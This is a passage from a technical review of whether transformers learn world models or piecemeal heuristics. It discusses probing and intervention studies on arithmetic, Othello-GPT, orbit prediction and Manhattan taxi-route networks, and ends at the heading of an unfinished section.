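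The papers disagree on whether one procedure explains the result. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circular features as part of a wider mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's own tests give this some support, since the helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Some internal signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as those for sums that begin with 9, don't fit on circles either. GPT-J also gets only 80.5% of its addition problems right, whereas exact rotation would get them all right. On the other side, Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that adds in parallel on circles of 2, 5 and 10, including when it works out which month comes some number of months later. It offers interventions on the circles as causal evidence. For addition, at least, "bag" seems too loose a word, because the rules fit together through a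 shared way of representing numbers.

### Longer numbers

Two paths, one that approximates the sum and one that finds its last digit, work well for two-digit numbers but badly for long ones. For a fifteen-digit sum, knowing the last digit still leaves about a hundred trillion candidates, and the approximate path would have to be correct to fourteen digits to choose among them. The middle digits need their own rules, each of which depends on whether a 1 is carried from the right.

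Videla's *Rune article companion* describes a test in which a Llama model had to continue a sequence of fifteen-digit numbers that rose by one each time. The number after 314582706999999 is 314582707000000. The model writes from left to right in chunks of three digits, so it has to change 706 to 707 before it writes the zeros that result from the same carry. In the best condition with carries this long, it was right 18.75% of the time, and its usual error was to repeat the previous number. These are informal results from a personal website, but one would expect the model to fail on long carries.

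Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, surveyed 180 language models and found that only 7% add reliably. Long chains of carries were a common cause of failure. Small transformers they trained only on arithmetic were right more than 99.999% of the time. They also copied the circuits of a six-digit addition model into a larger model, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused those circuits for both operations. So a transformer can learn a reliable procedure for long sums, but the survey suggests that training on general text usually doesn't produce one.

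No one appears to have published a measurement of how accurate the leading models of 2026 are on long arithmetic without a calculator or other tools. Results for older models aren't enough to determine this.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can trap lines in several directions, so the colour of a square may depend on much of the game so far.

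Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on randomly generated legal games to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far, such as "C3, C4, D5". It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarise how researchers found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT's activations. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, and more complex ones as little as 1.7% of the time. When Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer.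 Changing the encoded board also changed the predicted moves, so Othello-GPT passes both the decoding test and the use test. Singh and colleagues add that this representation seems to be the only one of its kind in the model, because when they removed the directions that the probes read and trained new probes, accuracy dropped to 33%, which is chance with three options.

A human player updates the board after every move, but a transformer can't easily do the same. When it processes move 20, its third layer can read only what the first two layers computed for earlier moves. The finished board for move 19 appears in later layers, which the third layer can't read. The network therefore has to work out each position largely from scratch, from the list of moves, in eight layers.

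It seems to do this with many local rules that are often right. According to one rule, if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule makes a mistake when B4 or C4 actually belongs to the player about to move, and other rules outweigh it only in later layers. Across many games, the encoded colour of a square shifts back and forth from layer to layer before it settles, as one would expect if many fallible rules were adding up.

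The rules for legal moves are easier to identify. Of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal, 75% have a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects them almost perfectly, either alone or together with other patterns that allow the same move. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed, which helps because corners and edges are rarely playable early on.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. With at most four questions in a row, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. To check that these neurons matter, the researchers chose a square and switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes it playable, such as a diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell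 below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where another pattern made the same move legal. The damage was specific but limited, and the network remained more than 99% accurate. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

Some evidence goes against the local rules. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 do not fit a short tree. Many attention heads appear to copy the colour of each square from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that changed that square. This resembles a weighted average more than a rule about a few discs. One experiment catalogued the neurons that seemed to detect a particular capture and switched off all the others in the layer. If the catalogued neurons were enough to update the board, the right discs should still have changed colour, but in most layers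 the result was no better than with every neuron off. The experiment covered a narrow family of rules and may have contained a programming error. Local rules explain fairly well how the network gets from a board to the legal moves, but how it works out who owns each disc is less certain, and a compact algorithm may exist alongside the rules.

### A world model made of heuristics

Othello-GPT can be described as both a "bag of heuristics" and a "world model", because the first term concerns how the network computes something and the second concerns what information it ends up with. Each rule looks at a few squares and can be wrong, but together the rules produce an almost perfectly correct board, which the later layers use to find legal moves. The network also contains information about how the board changes, though it is spread over many rules.

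Othello-GPT is weak support for the sufficiency claim, because its many rules produce a model of the board. It may have stored so many rules because its 25 million parameters are far more than the game requires, and a smaller network might have to learn a more compact solution. Singh and colleagues cite work by Hazineh and colleagues that found a linear board representation even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. Cutting capacity this far evidently doesn't remove the board representation, but it's unclear whether the rules that produce it become more general.

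### Detours in Othello

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the behavioural test to two versions of Othello-GPT. One was trained on the synthetic games described above, and the other on games from real championships. Both nearly always predict legal moves in ordinary play and do well when tested with probes.

The test gives separate scores for openings that lead to the same board (*compression*) and openings that lead to different boards (*distinction*). A perfect score is 1. The synthetic version scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The championship version scored 0.00 on compression, and 0.65 and 0.27 on the two measures of distinction.

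The score of zero is a little harsh, because the test counts a move as possible only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and one disagreement in 30 sampled continuations is a failure. A network that has learned from strong players will also give low probabilities to moves that are legal but bad. The detour test avoids this problem because it only requires legal play. The network plays out a game, but with some probability the experimenters replace its move with another legal one. The replacement is either random or adversarial, meaning the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The score is the share of games in which every move was legal.

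| Moves replaced | Trained on synthetic games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1%, random | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 10%, random | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 10%, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50%, adversarial | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Even the 0.66 overstates how well the championship version handles detours. A full game has about 60 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, more than half of the games contain none. Only about a quarter of the games with a detour can have stayed legal.

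The two versions share an architecture, so the difference must come from their training games, not their capacity. The variety of the games could explain it, or perhaps their number, since a computer can generate as many synthetic games as needed. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar advantage for random training data in networks trained on routes through Manhattan.

The synthetic version is also the network in which researchers found the local rules, so a bag of heuristics can pass a behavioural test for a world model. But detours are a much easier test for this version because it was trained on random legal moves, and a game with random detours resembles its training games. For the championship version, the same detours lead to positions that strong players almost never reach. Only that version was tested under a real distribution shift, and it failed almost at once.

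## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Planetary motion has two good theories, one deeper than the other, whereas Othello has nothing deeper than its board and rules. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and his geometry predicts positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also covers cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

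A network that predicts orbits well could have learned either theory, or shortcuts that amount to neither. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer had learned Newton's. They trained the network, which had 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets that do not affect one another. It received the positions at intervals of a week or six months and had to predict the next ones. They encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each representing a strip of space about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one astronomical unit is the distance from the earth to the sun).

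The network predicts orbits very well in planetary systems it has never seen. Its mean squared error one step ahead is 0.00000002, compared with 0.00012 for repeating the planet's last position and 0.075 for guessing the average position on its orbit. Its error in distance is about 80 times smaller than that of repeating the last position. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error is 0.00004, with a margin of uncertainty almost as large, compared with 0.04 for repeating the last position and 0.14 for guessing the average.

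### The inductive bias probe

Accuracy on orbits can't show which theory the network learned, because both theories predict the same positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network learns something new. A learning system's *inductive bias* is the set of functions it tends to arrive at when it extrapolates from a few examples. Their *inductive bias probe* tests whether a trained network extrapolates as a proposed world model allows. The probe relies on *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a trained network on a new task.

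The simplest case is a counter that moves along a row of five squares. The network has learned to continue lists of moves (left, right or stay), and the proposed world model is the counter's current square.

1. The experimenters toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1.
2. They take 100 lists of moves and give each the label of the square where it ends.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples and have it label other lists.
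4. They repeat this with new coin tosses, always starting from the original network, until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.

If the network extrapolates from the square, every copy should give the same label to two lists that end on the same square. Labels for lists that end on different squares should match no more often than chance. The probe scores each property separately, with 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for an uninformative network. The transformer scored 0.48 on lists ending on the same square and 0.68 on lists ending on different squares, although every move it ranked first was legal.

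The state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. Each small dataset for the orbits paired inputs with a random weighted sum of these numbers. Vafa and colleagues also fitted a comparison model, the *oracle*, which received the six numbers directly. A network that extrapolated from the state should have made similar predictions for two inputs whenever the oracle did. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

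This comparison is a little unfair. The oracle received the planet's mass, while the transformer had almost no way to infer it from positions, because a small planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. A second experiment largely addresses this problem. It used pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which do affect the motion, and gave the network two labelled points from every test trajectory, but the results were still poor.

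### Force laws from the network's predictions

Newton's law also allows a more specific test, since it determines the force from the state. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the eight planets of the solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces for the two most similar labelled states did well on the same task, so the labels contained enough information for a system that had the right state.

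They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They applied *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
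| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles m₁m₂/r², and three of them do not include the distance. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples. In the experiment with comparable masses, the formula for the transformer was m₁/exp(r), which does decrease with distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, and they attribute this to piecemeal heuristics. That goes further than the evidence. The five samples are random draws from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set, and no physical property distinguishes them. When no short formula fits, a search can easily return a different poorly fitting formula each time. The result is good evidence that the force predictions follow no simple law, but it doesn't show that the network contains several laws. In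 the arithmetic studies, researchers found individual rules in individual neurons and switched them off, but nobody seems to have done this for the orbit network.

A smaller experiment gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them. The prompt described an orbit around the sun but did not identify the ten values as forces. The masses within one system stay the same, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance, and one known force is enough to calculate the rest. Most of the models' answers were still poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But it does distinguish being trained on a law from using it, because these models' training explicitly included Newton's laws, as Vafa (2025) points out in a thread about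 the paper.

### Failure to transfer

The inductive bias probe is a demanding behavioural test because it examines what a network does while learning. A network may fail because it lacks the proposed world model, or because it contains the right information in a form that fine-tuning on 100 examples doesn't pick up, since fine-tuning adjusts the parameters in whatever direction reduces the error fastest.

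Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gives a clear example of the second case. Park trained transformers on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates, yet the network trained on all seven tasks developed a map of the world in its activations. Park then fine-tuned this network on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The network had the map in both cases, but whether the new cities were added to it depended on the fine-tuning task. The parallel with Vafa and colleagues is only partial, because they ask new questions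 about a known world, while Park adds new places to one.

A transformer trained on Othello also had low scores on the probe, with 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Yet linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from the activations of a similar network. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the low scores: the network was much worse at separating two boards that allow the same next moves (0.46) than two that allow different ones (0.63). When they fine-tuned a network to write out the board, it often wrote an incorrect board that had the same legal moves as the true one. Predicting the next move requires no more than knowing which moves are legal, so training does little to favour finer distinctions between boards.

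Vafa and colleagues also argue that the probe is useful in practice because networks that score well on it learn new tasks better. They fine-tuned ten networks to answer three questions about Othello boards, such as whether black has more discs than white. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the results and a ratio of the two probe scores, but leave out the signs. Recalculating from the scores in the paper gives correlations with accuracy of about −0.5, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with worse learning. Networks that had never seen an Othello game had higher ratios than trained ones in four of the five architectures, but did worse on every question.

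The problem may lie in the ratio itself, which divides the first score by one minus the second and so becomes very large for a network that gives almost unrelated answers to every input. The two separate scores may still be informative, but the evidence that they predict success on new tasks is much weaker than it looks.

### Kepler's model inside the network

Newton's law may also be the wrong thing to look for in a network that has only predicted orbits. In his thread, Vafa concedes that Newton "didn't add much" for someone who cares only about orbits, and says the law is valuable because of the other problems it solves. A network trained only on orbits has had no chance to benefit from the law's use in those problems.

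In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain and repair the failure. They first found a basic problem with using 7,000 tokens per coordinate, which is that tokens for neighbouring strips of space start out as unrelated as any other pair, so the network has to learn which strips lie side by side. They trained a linear probe to read the true coordinates from the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The probe explained only 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86), and a circular orbit in the real coordinates became four blurred clumps in the learned ones. It is hard to compute a distance from such a map, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared. However, the network may hold a better map in a form that a linear probe misses.

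Extra capacity did not solve this problem. In tests on simple waves, more data and fewer tokens improved the map, but lengthening embeddings beyond about eight numbers hardly helped. With 7,000 tokens, lengthening embeddings from 32 numbers to 768 made little difference and may have made the map worse. Cutting the number of tokens to 128 improved the map greatly.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Their new dataset was simpler than the original, with one planet, a star of fixed mass and 100 positions per orbit. The network received the first 50 and generated the other 50 one at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. Small errors built up quickly, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

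Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random errors to the input positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network had to learn to recover from slightly wrong inputs. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, for orbits whose longer radius was between 0.5 and 2. Larger errors obscured the signal. With the best noise level, the network was more accurate than any version with tokens, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, it was less accurate than the best token version when data were plentiful.

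The noise made the network stable but did not lead it to use Newton's law of gravity. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). Liu and colleagues infer that the network fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done.

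### A memory of two positions

The next step was to shorten the network's memory. Newton's law does not need a long history. If the time step Δt is small, the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Liu and colleagues therefore reduced the context from 100 positions to 2, which leaves too little history to fit a curve directly. The R² for the force rose from about 0.9 to 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell from 0.998 to about 0.9. Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

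This is the most direct evidence so far that a restriction can push a network towards a more structured model. But the restriction was on memory, and limiting the number of parameters might have a different effect. The experimenters also imposed the restriction, and training alone would not have favoured it, because networks with longer contexts predicted the orbits more accurately. The force-based network therefore performed worse than the other at the task it was trained on, which is the opposite of what the necessity claim requires.

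Noise seems to favour the ellipse, while restricted memory has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues attribute the long-context network's accuracy to a curve through many points being less sensitive to errors in any one of them. This is plausible because the time step in their dataset was 0.2, so at a distance of 1 from the star, gravity moves the next position by only about 0.04. Random errors of 0.1 in the last two positions would easily hide that shift, but an average over 100 positions could still reveal the shape of the orbit. Sensor noise in the control loop also favoured the controller that used a long history of errors.

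The fixed mass of the star also made the force-based solution easier, because the force depended only on the planet's position and the same rule applied to every orbit. In the original data, stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun, so a network would need at least three positions to determine how strongly a star pulls. It is not known whether a network with a short context would also learn the force-based solution from that data.

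Linear probes test only what can be decoded from a network, and here they separate the two models less sharply than the labels "Kepler" and "Newton" suggest. If the star's mass is known, two successive positions determine the planet's velocity, and position and velocity together determine the whole ellipse. Both networks therefore have enough information to compute both the ellipse and the force, but they differ in which one they represent in a form that a linear probe can easily read. Liu and colleagues did not change the encoded force to see whether the predicted path would change accordingly. They speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations far outside its training data. Fine-tuning both networks to predict forces, the test Vafa and colleagues used, would be an obvious way to check.

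### Whether an ellipse is enough

The paper describes the long-context network as a curve-fitter that is "effectively memorizing the training distribution". Liu, in a blog post about the same work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, considers it a valid world model and argues that world models are not unique. Most people, for example, can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations.

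Control theory supports the blog post's view. A model can generate an orbit as an ellipse with the right timing, using a few numbers fitted to past observations, much as the oscillator in the heated room generated the daily wave. A network that works this way is a poor example of competence through capacity alone, even if it has not learned the law of gravity.

The timing of the motion also matters, but the probes for the ellipse tested only its shape and orientation. In a related experiment on circular motion, Liu (2026), in *Physics 2*, found that a transformer followed the right path at first. Over longer stretches, its predictions stayed close to the circle but began to jump around on it, so the network still preserved the radius but no longer followed the rule for moving from one point to the next.

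Under Kepler's third law, an orbit's frequency is proportional to its size raised to the power −1.5. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports an exponent of −1.4991 from a network trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. This close match is less impressive than it seems, because any system that predicts these orbits accurately must get their frequencies right, and its predictions will then follow the law whether or not the system represents it as a law.

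Networks can learn forces when given stronger assumptions. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had his laws of motion built in. Liu suggests a less direct approach, training a network on more kinds of motion. Ellipses describe a planet orbiting a star but not chaotic systems, such as three bodies of similar mass, while Newton's laws describe both. Training on both would test the necessity claim better than shortening the context does, because calculating forces would then make the network more accurate on its training task.

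## Taxi routes in Manhattan and the failure on detours

A street map is a simpler world model than a law of gravity. It is a finite list of intersections and the streets that connect them, and a network that has learned it should be able to continue the route from any intersection, however the taxi got there. The 2024 paper in which Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks with detours is mainly about navigation in Manhattan.

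The map of Manhattan is a graph with 4,580 nodes for intersections and 9,846 edges for streets. Each edge runs one way and has one of eight compass labels, such as N or SW. A typical node has two legal exits. The network receives a route as a series of tokens: the origin, the destination, fewer than 100 compass directions and an end marker. It never receives coordinates or a list of streets.

There were three sets of training routes.

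- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes that join the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 by the shortest way.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes between such points, each the shortest under one of 50 random patterns of traffic.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes that start anywhere and take legal turns at random.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters and analysed the one that did best on each set, which was the small network for shortest paths and the large one for the other two. All three did very well by the usual measures. Their top-ranked next move was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, even for pairs of places that were not in the training data. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes recovered the current intersection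 in at least 91% of cases.

### Compression and distinction

A network that predicted exactly the legal next moves in every situation would have recovered the whole map. But a network that is almost always right about the next move can be very far from recovering it. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows, and a program gives every column a probability of 1/7 regardless of earlier moves. This program contains no information about the board. But each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions have no full column, and in all of these any move the program picks is legal.

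The test is too easy because two different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. For one pair in the paper, it takes at least four moves to reveal a difference, and about 10²⁸ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards. A better test has to use longer continuations.

The *distinction* test uses two routes that lead to different states, where a state is the current intersection together with the destination. Some continuations are legal from one state but not the other, and the shortest of these form the *boundary* between the states. *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other. *Precision* is the share of the network's own boundary that reflects a real difference between the states. The Connect-4 program has a recall of zero for every pair of boards because it accepts every move on every board.

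The *compression* test uses two routes that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so any continuation that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other is an error. The test uses the same number of sampled continuations and the same 1% threshold as for Othello.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
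| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network tells states apart almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. Its compression score depends heavily on the threshold, rising from 0.16 at 10% to 0.79 at 0.01%. At 0.0001% the score reaches 0.99, but the network then accepts so much that its recall on distinction drops to 0.11.

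Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm that added a real street wherever it could and invented one only when a route made an illegal move. For the random-walk network, the result included streets labelled northwest that faced east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the others. As a control, they took correct routes and changed moves at random, at the network's error rate. The control map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was not just making random errors on a correct map, and that all three networks were very far from recovering the true one.

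### The results with detours

The detour test, like the one for Othello, replaces some of the network's moves with random or adversarial ones, but the destination always stays reachable. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
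| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path network is even more fragile than the 0.66 suggests, because a single detour probably ruined nearly every route it occurred on. Routes in its training data average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of routes contain one. The share of valid routes also fell by about a third.

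The random-walk network is much more robust to detours. It made no errors with 10% detours, and about half of its routes were still valid when an adversary chose three moves out of four. MIT's press article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but this network failed only at the most extreme settings.

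The most likely cause of the difference is the variety of the routes, as MIT's article also suggests. Capacity doesn't explain it, because the noisy shortest-path network has the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk network and did no better than the small network. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because the noisy shortest-path network processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, while the random-walk network processed 4.7 billion in one pass.

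### A map inside the random-walk network

Compression, distinction and detours all test behaviour, so they can't show whether the network has a bad map or uses a good one badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the large random-walk network to find out which.

At every layer, the network represents its current situation as a list of 1,600 numbers, called activations. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The difference is a direction in 1,600-dimensional space, which serves as the *feature* for that intersection. To read the taxi's position, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this gave the right answer 99.7% of the time.

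They then tested whether the network uses this information. In each trial, the taxi stood one move from its goal, and they chose another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. They subtracted the feature of the true intersection and added that of the other one. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been right at the other intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when they used features of random intersections. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the edit worked in more than half of the trials.

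A map has to specify where each street leads as well as list the intersections. The features contain the legal exits, since passing a feature through the network's output stage gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections. To look for the streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the feature of one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which other feature grew most. For 77% of the 8,934 streets tested, the feature that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection, and for 93% the correct one was among the top five. Linear probes, which test only whether information can be decoded, predicted the next intersection correctly 89% of the time at intersections left out of the probes' training.

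The evidence for the streets is a little weaker than the evidence for the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted features into two smaller random-walk networks, the correct next intersection was in the top five for only 40% of streets in one and 18% in the other, although both networks navigate better than the large one. They suspect that the artificial prompt, which supplies a single earlier position, works badly for some networks. If so, a low score would be only weak evidence that a network has not stored the streets, although a high score would still be good evidence that it has.

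The large network also appears to update its position with each move. Erasing position information from earlier moves lowered the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 15% on routes of about 30 moves. Keeping only the most recent earlier position brought accuracy back to 60%, and keeping the last six brought it to 92%. Othello-GPT, in contrast, seems to work out each board largely from scratch. Updating a stored position is closer to what control engineers mean by an internal model, which has a state and a rule for changing that state.

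### The goal compass

To reach a destination, the network chooses among legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a circular representation of the direction from the taxi to its goal. The researchers could read this direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves with a median deviation of 18 degrees.

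With the compass removed, over 99% of moves were still legal, but for goals at least 18 moves away, the share of routes that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%. So the map and the compass have separate functions, and the experimenters could disable the compass without damaging the map.

The compass is a heuristic, since heading towards the goal is usually but not always the best way through a grid of one-way streets. It also resembles error feedback, because it pushes the taxi towards the goal from any position. The network therefore combines a fairly accurate model with a cruder rule that depends on that model.

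### Interference between stored intersections

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. The network has 4,516 intersection features in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and it packs them more tightly than necessary. About 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so a signal of strength 100 for one intersection also registers as about 67 for its nearest neighbour.

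This does no harm while the signal for the true position is strong. If the signal has strength s and another intersection overlaps with it by a fraction c, the true intersection leads by s(1 − c). The activations also contain fluctuating activity unrelated to the true position, which Beckmann and colleagues treat as noise. Its typical strength along any one feature is about 50. An intersection with almost no overlap needs about nine times the typical noise to overtake a signal of 500, but only about three times to overtake a signal of 171. Noise that large is rare at any single intersection, but likely to occur at one or more of the 4,500. This calculation is rough because the noise is not purely random. Averaging over 24 visits to an intersection reduced it to 30% of its original size, whereas purely random noise would have fallen to about 21%.

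The noise in this network arises during the computation, whereas the control loop's noise came from a sensor outside the controller. Crowding makes the network more vulnerable to this noise.

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. This also limits the damage from errors. If the strongest feature belongs to a close neighbour of the true one, the next move will probably still be legal, and the earlier positions can correct the mistake a few moves later. Under the conditions of the map-drawing test, the strongest feature was wrong at 1.5% of steps, and the network recovered from 68% of these errors within five moves. An Othello network's tendency to group boards with the same legal moves looked like a defect in the study of orbits, but in the taxi network similar grouping is partly a safeguard.

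### How the routes fail

The signal for the true position weakens when the taxi is far from its goal, especially late in a route. Training almost never produces that combination. In a typical training route the goal is 9 moves from the start, but the random pairs in the map-drawing test are typically 32 moves apart. States with at least 60 moves behind the taxi and at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of ordinary states and 5.4% of the states in that test. These states account for 57% of the routes that leave the streets.

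Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves from this test by what the position signal was doing just before.

- In a *fatal slip*, the strongest feature belongs to a wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one but has different legal moves.
- In a *silent slip*, the true intersection is still strongest, but weaker features of wrong intersections add enough to an illegal move to make it likely.
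- In *full corruption*, the signal is so weak that the strongest feature has almost nothing in common with the true one.
- In a *give-up slip*, a separate feature that promotes stopping has become active late in a long route, and the position noise is unusually high.

| Failure | Map-drawing test | Detour test | Compression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| Silent slip | 24% | 9% | 22% |
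| Full corruption | 29% | 49% | 39% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | 9% | 14% |

For most of the remaining 6% in the map-drawing test, random sampling picked an illegal move even though the network had given illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%.

If interference causes these failures, repairing the position signal should prevent them. Removing the position noise cut the probability of an illegal move by 80% in fatal slips, 90% in silent slips, 63% in full corruption and 74% in give-up slips. Strengthening the true signal cut it by 56% in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. In the detour test, random edits of the same size cut it by at most 9%.

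The network couldn't have made these repairs itself, because the experimenters had to supply the taxi's true position. But the position would help only if the network had stored which moves are legal there. The success of the repairs is therefore good evidence that the network's map was intact and that the network had failed to track the taxi's position.

### The behavioural tests reconsidered

Beckmann and colleagues reran the adversarial detour test with a 75% chance of a detour. The network reached its goal on 63% of routes, compared with 51% in the original study. The original study's standard errors imply that each of its figures came from only about 100 routes. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than a move the network chose. But the lowest-ranked move usually leads away from the goal, so a long series of them takes the taxi into the late and distant states where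 the signal is weak.

The low compression score also has a different explanation, because the network made its errors during the long continuations that followed the routes. At the end of both routes, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the goal farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. For this network, the test mainly measures how reliably it can complete a long and unusual journey. A high score can also mislead. Early in the training of a smaller network, compression was 0.40 although fewer than 2% of its routes in the map-drawing test stayed on the streets.

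An accurate map combined with a mistaken position can also produce the strange map that Vafa and colleagues drew. For their control, they assumed that a network with the right map would make mistakes at random. But the network's mistakes follow a pattern, because an illegal move would often be legal at another intersection whose feature is active.

So the original results hold, but the conclusion that the random-walk network lacks an accurate map is wrong. The network has one, and distribution shift corrupted its use of it. Some of the failure remains unexplained. Adding the feature of the correct intersection after every move raised the share of legal routes in the map-drawing test from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised success on detours only from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

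### Less width and more training

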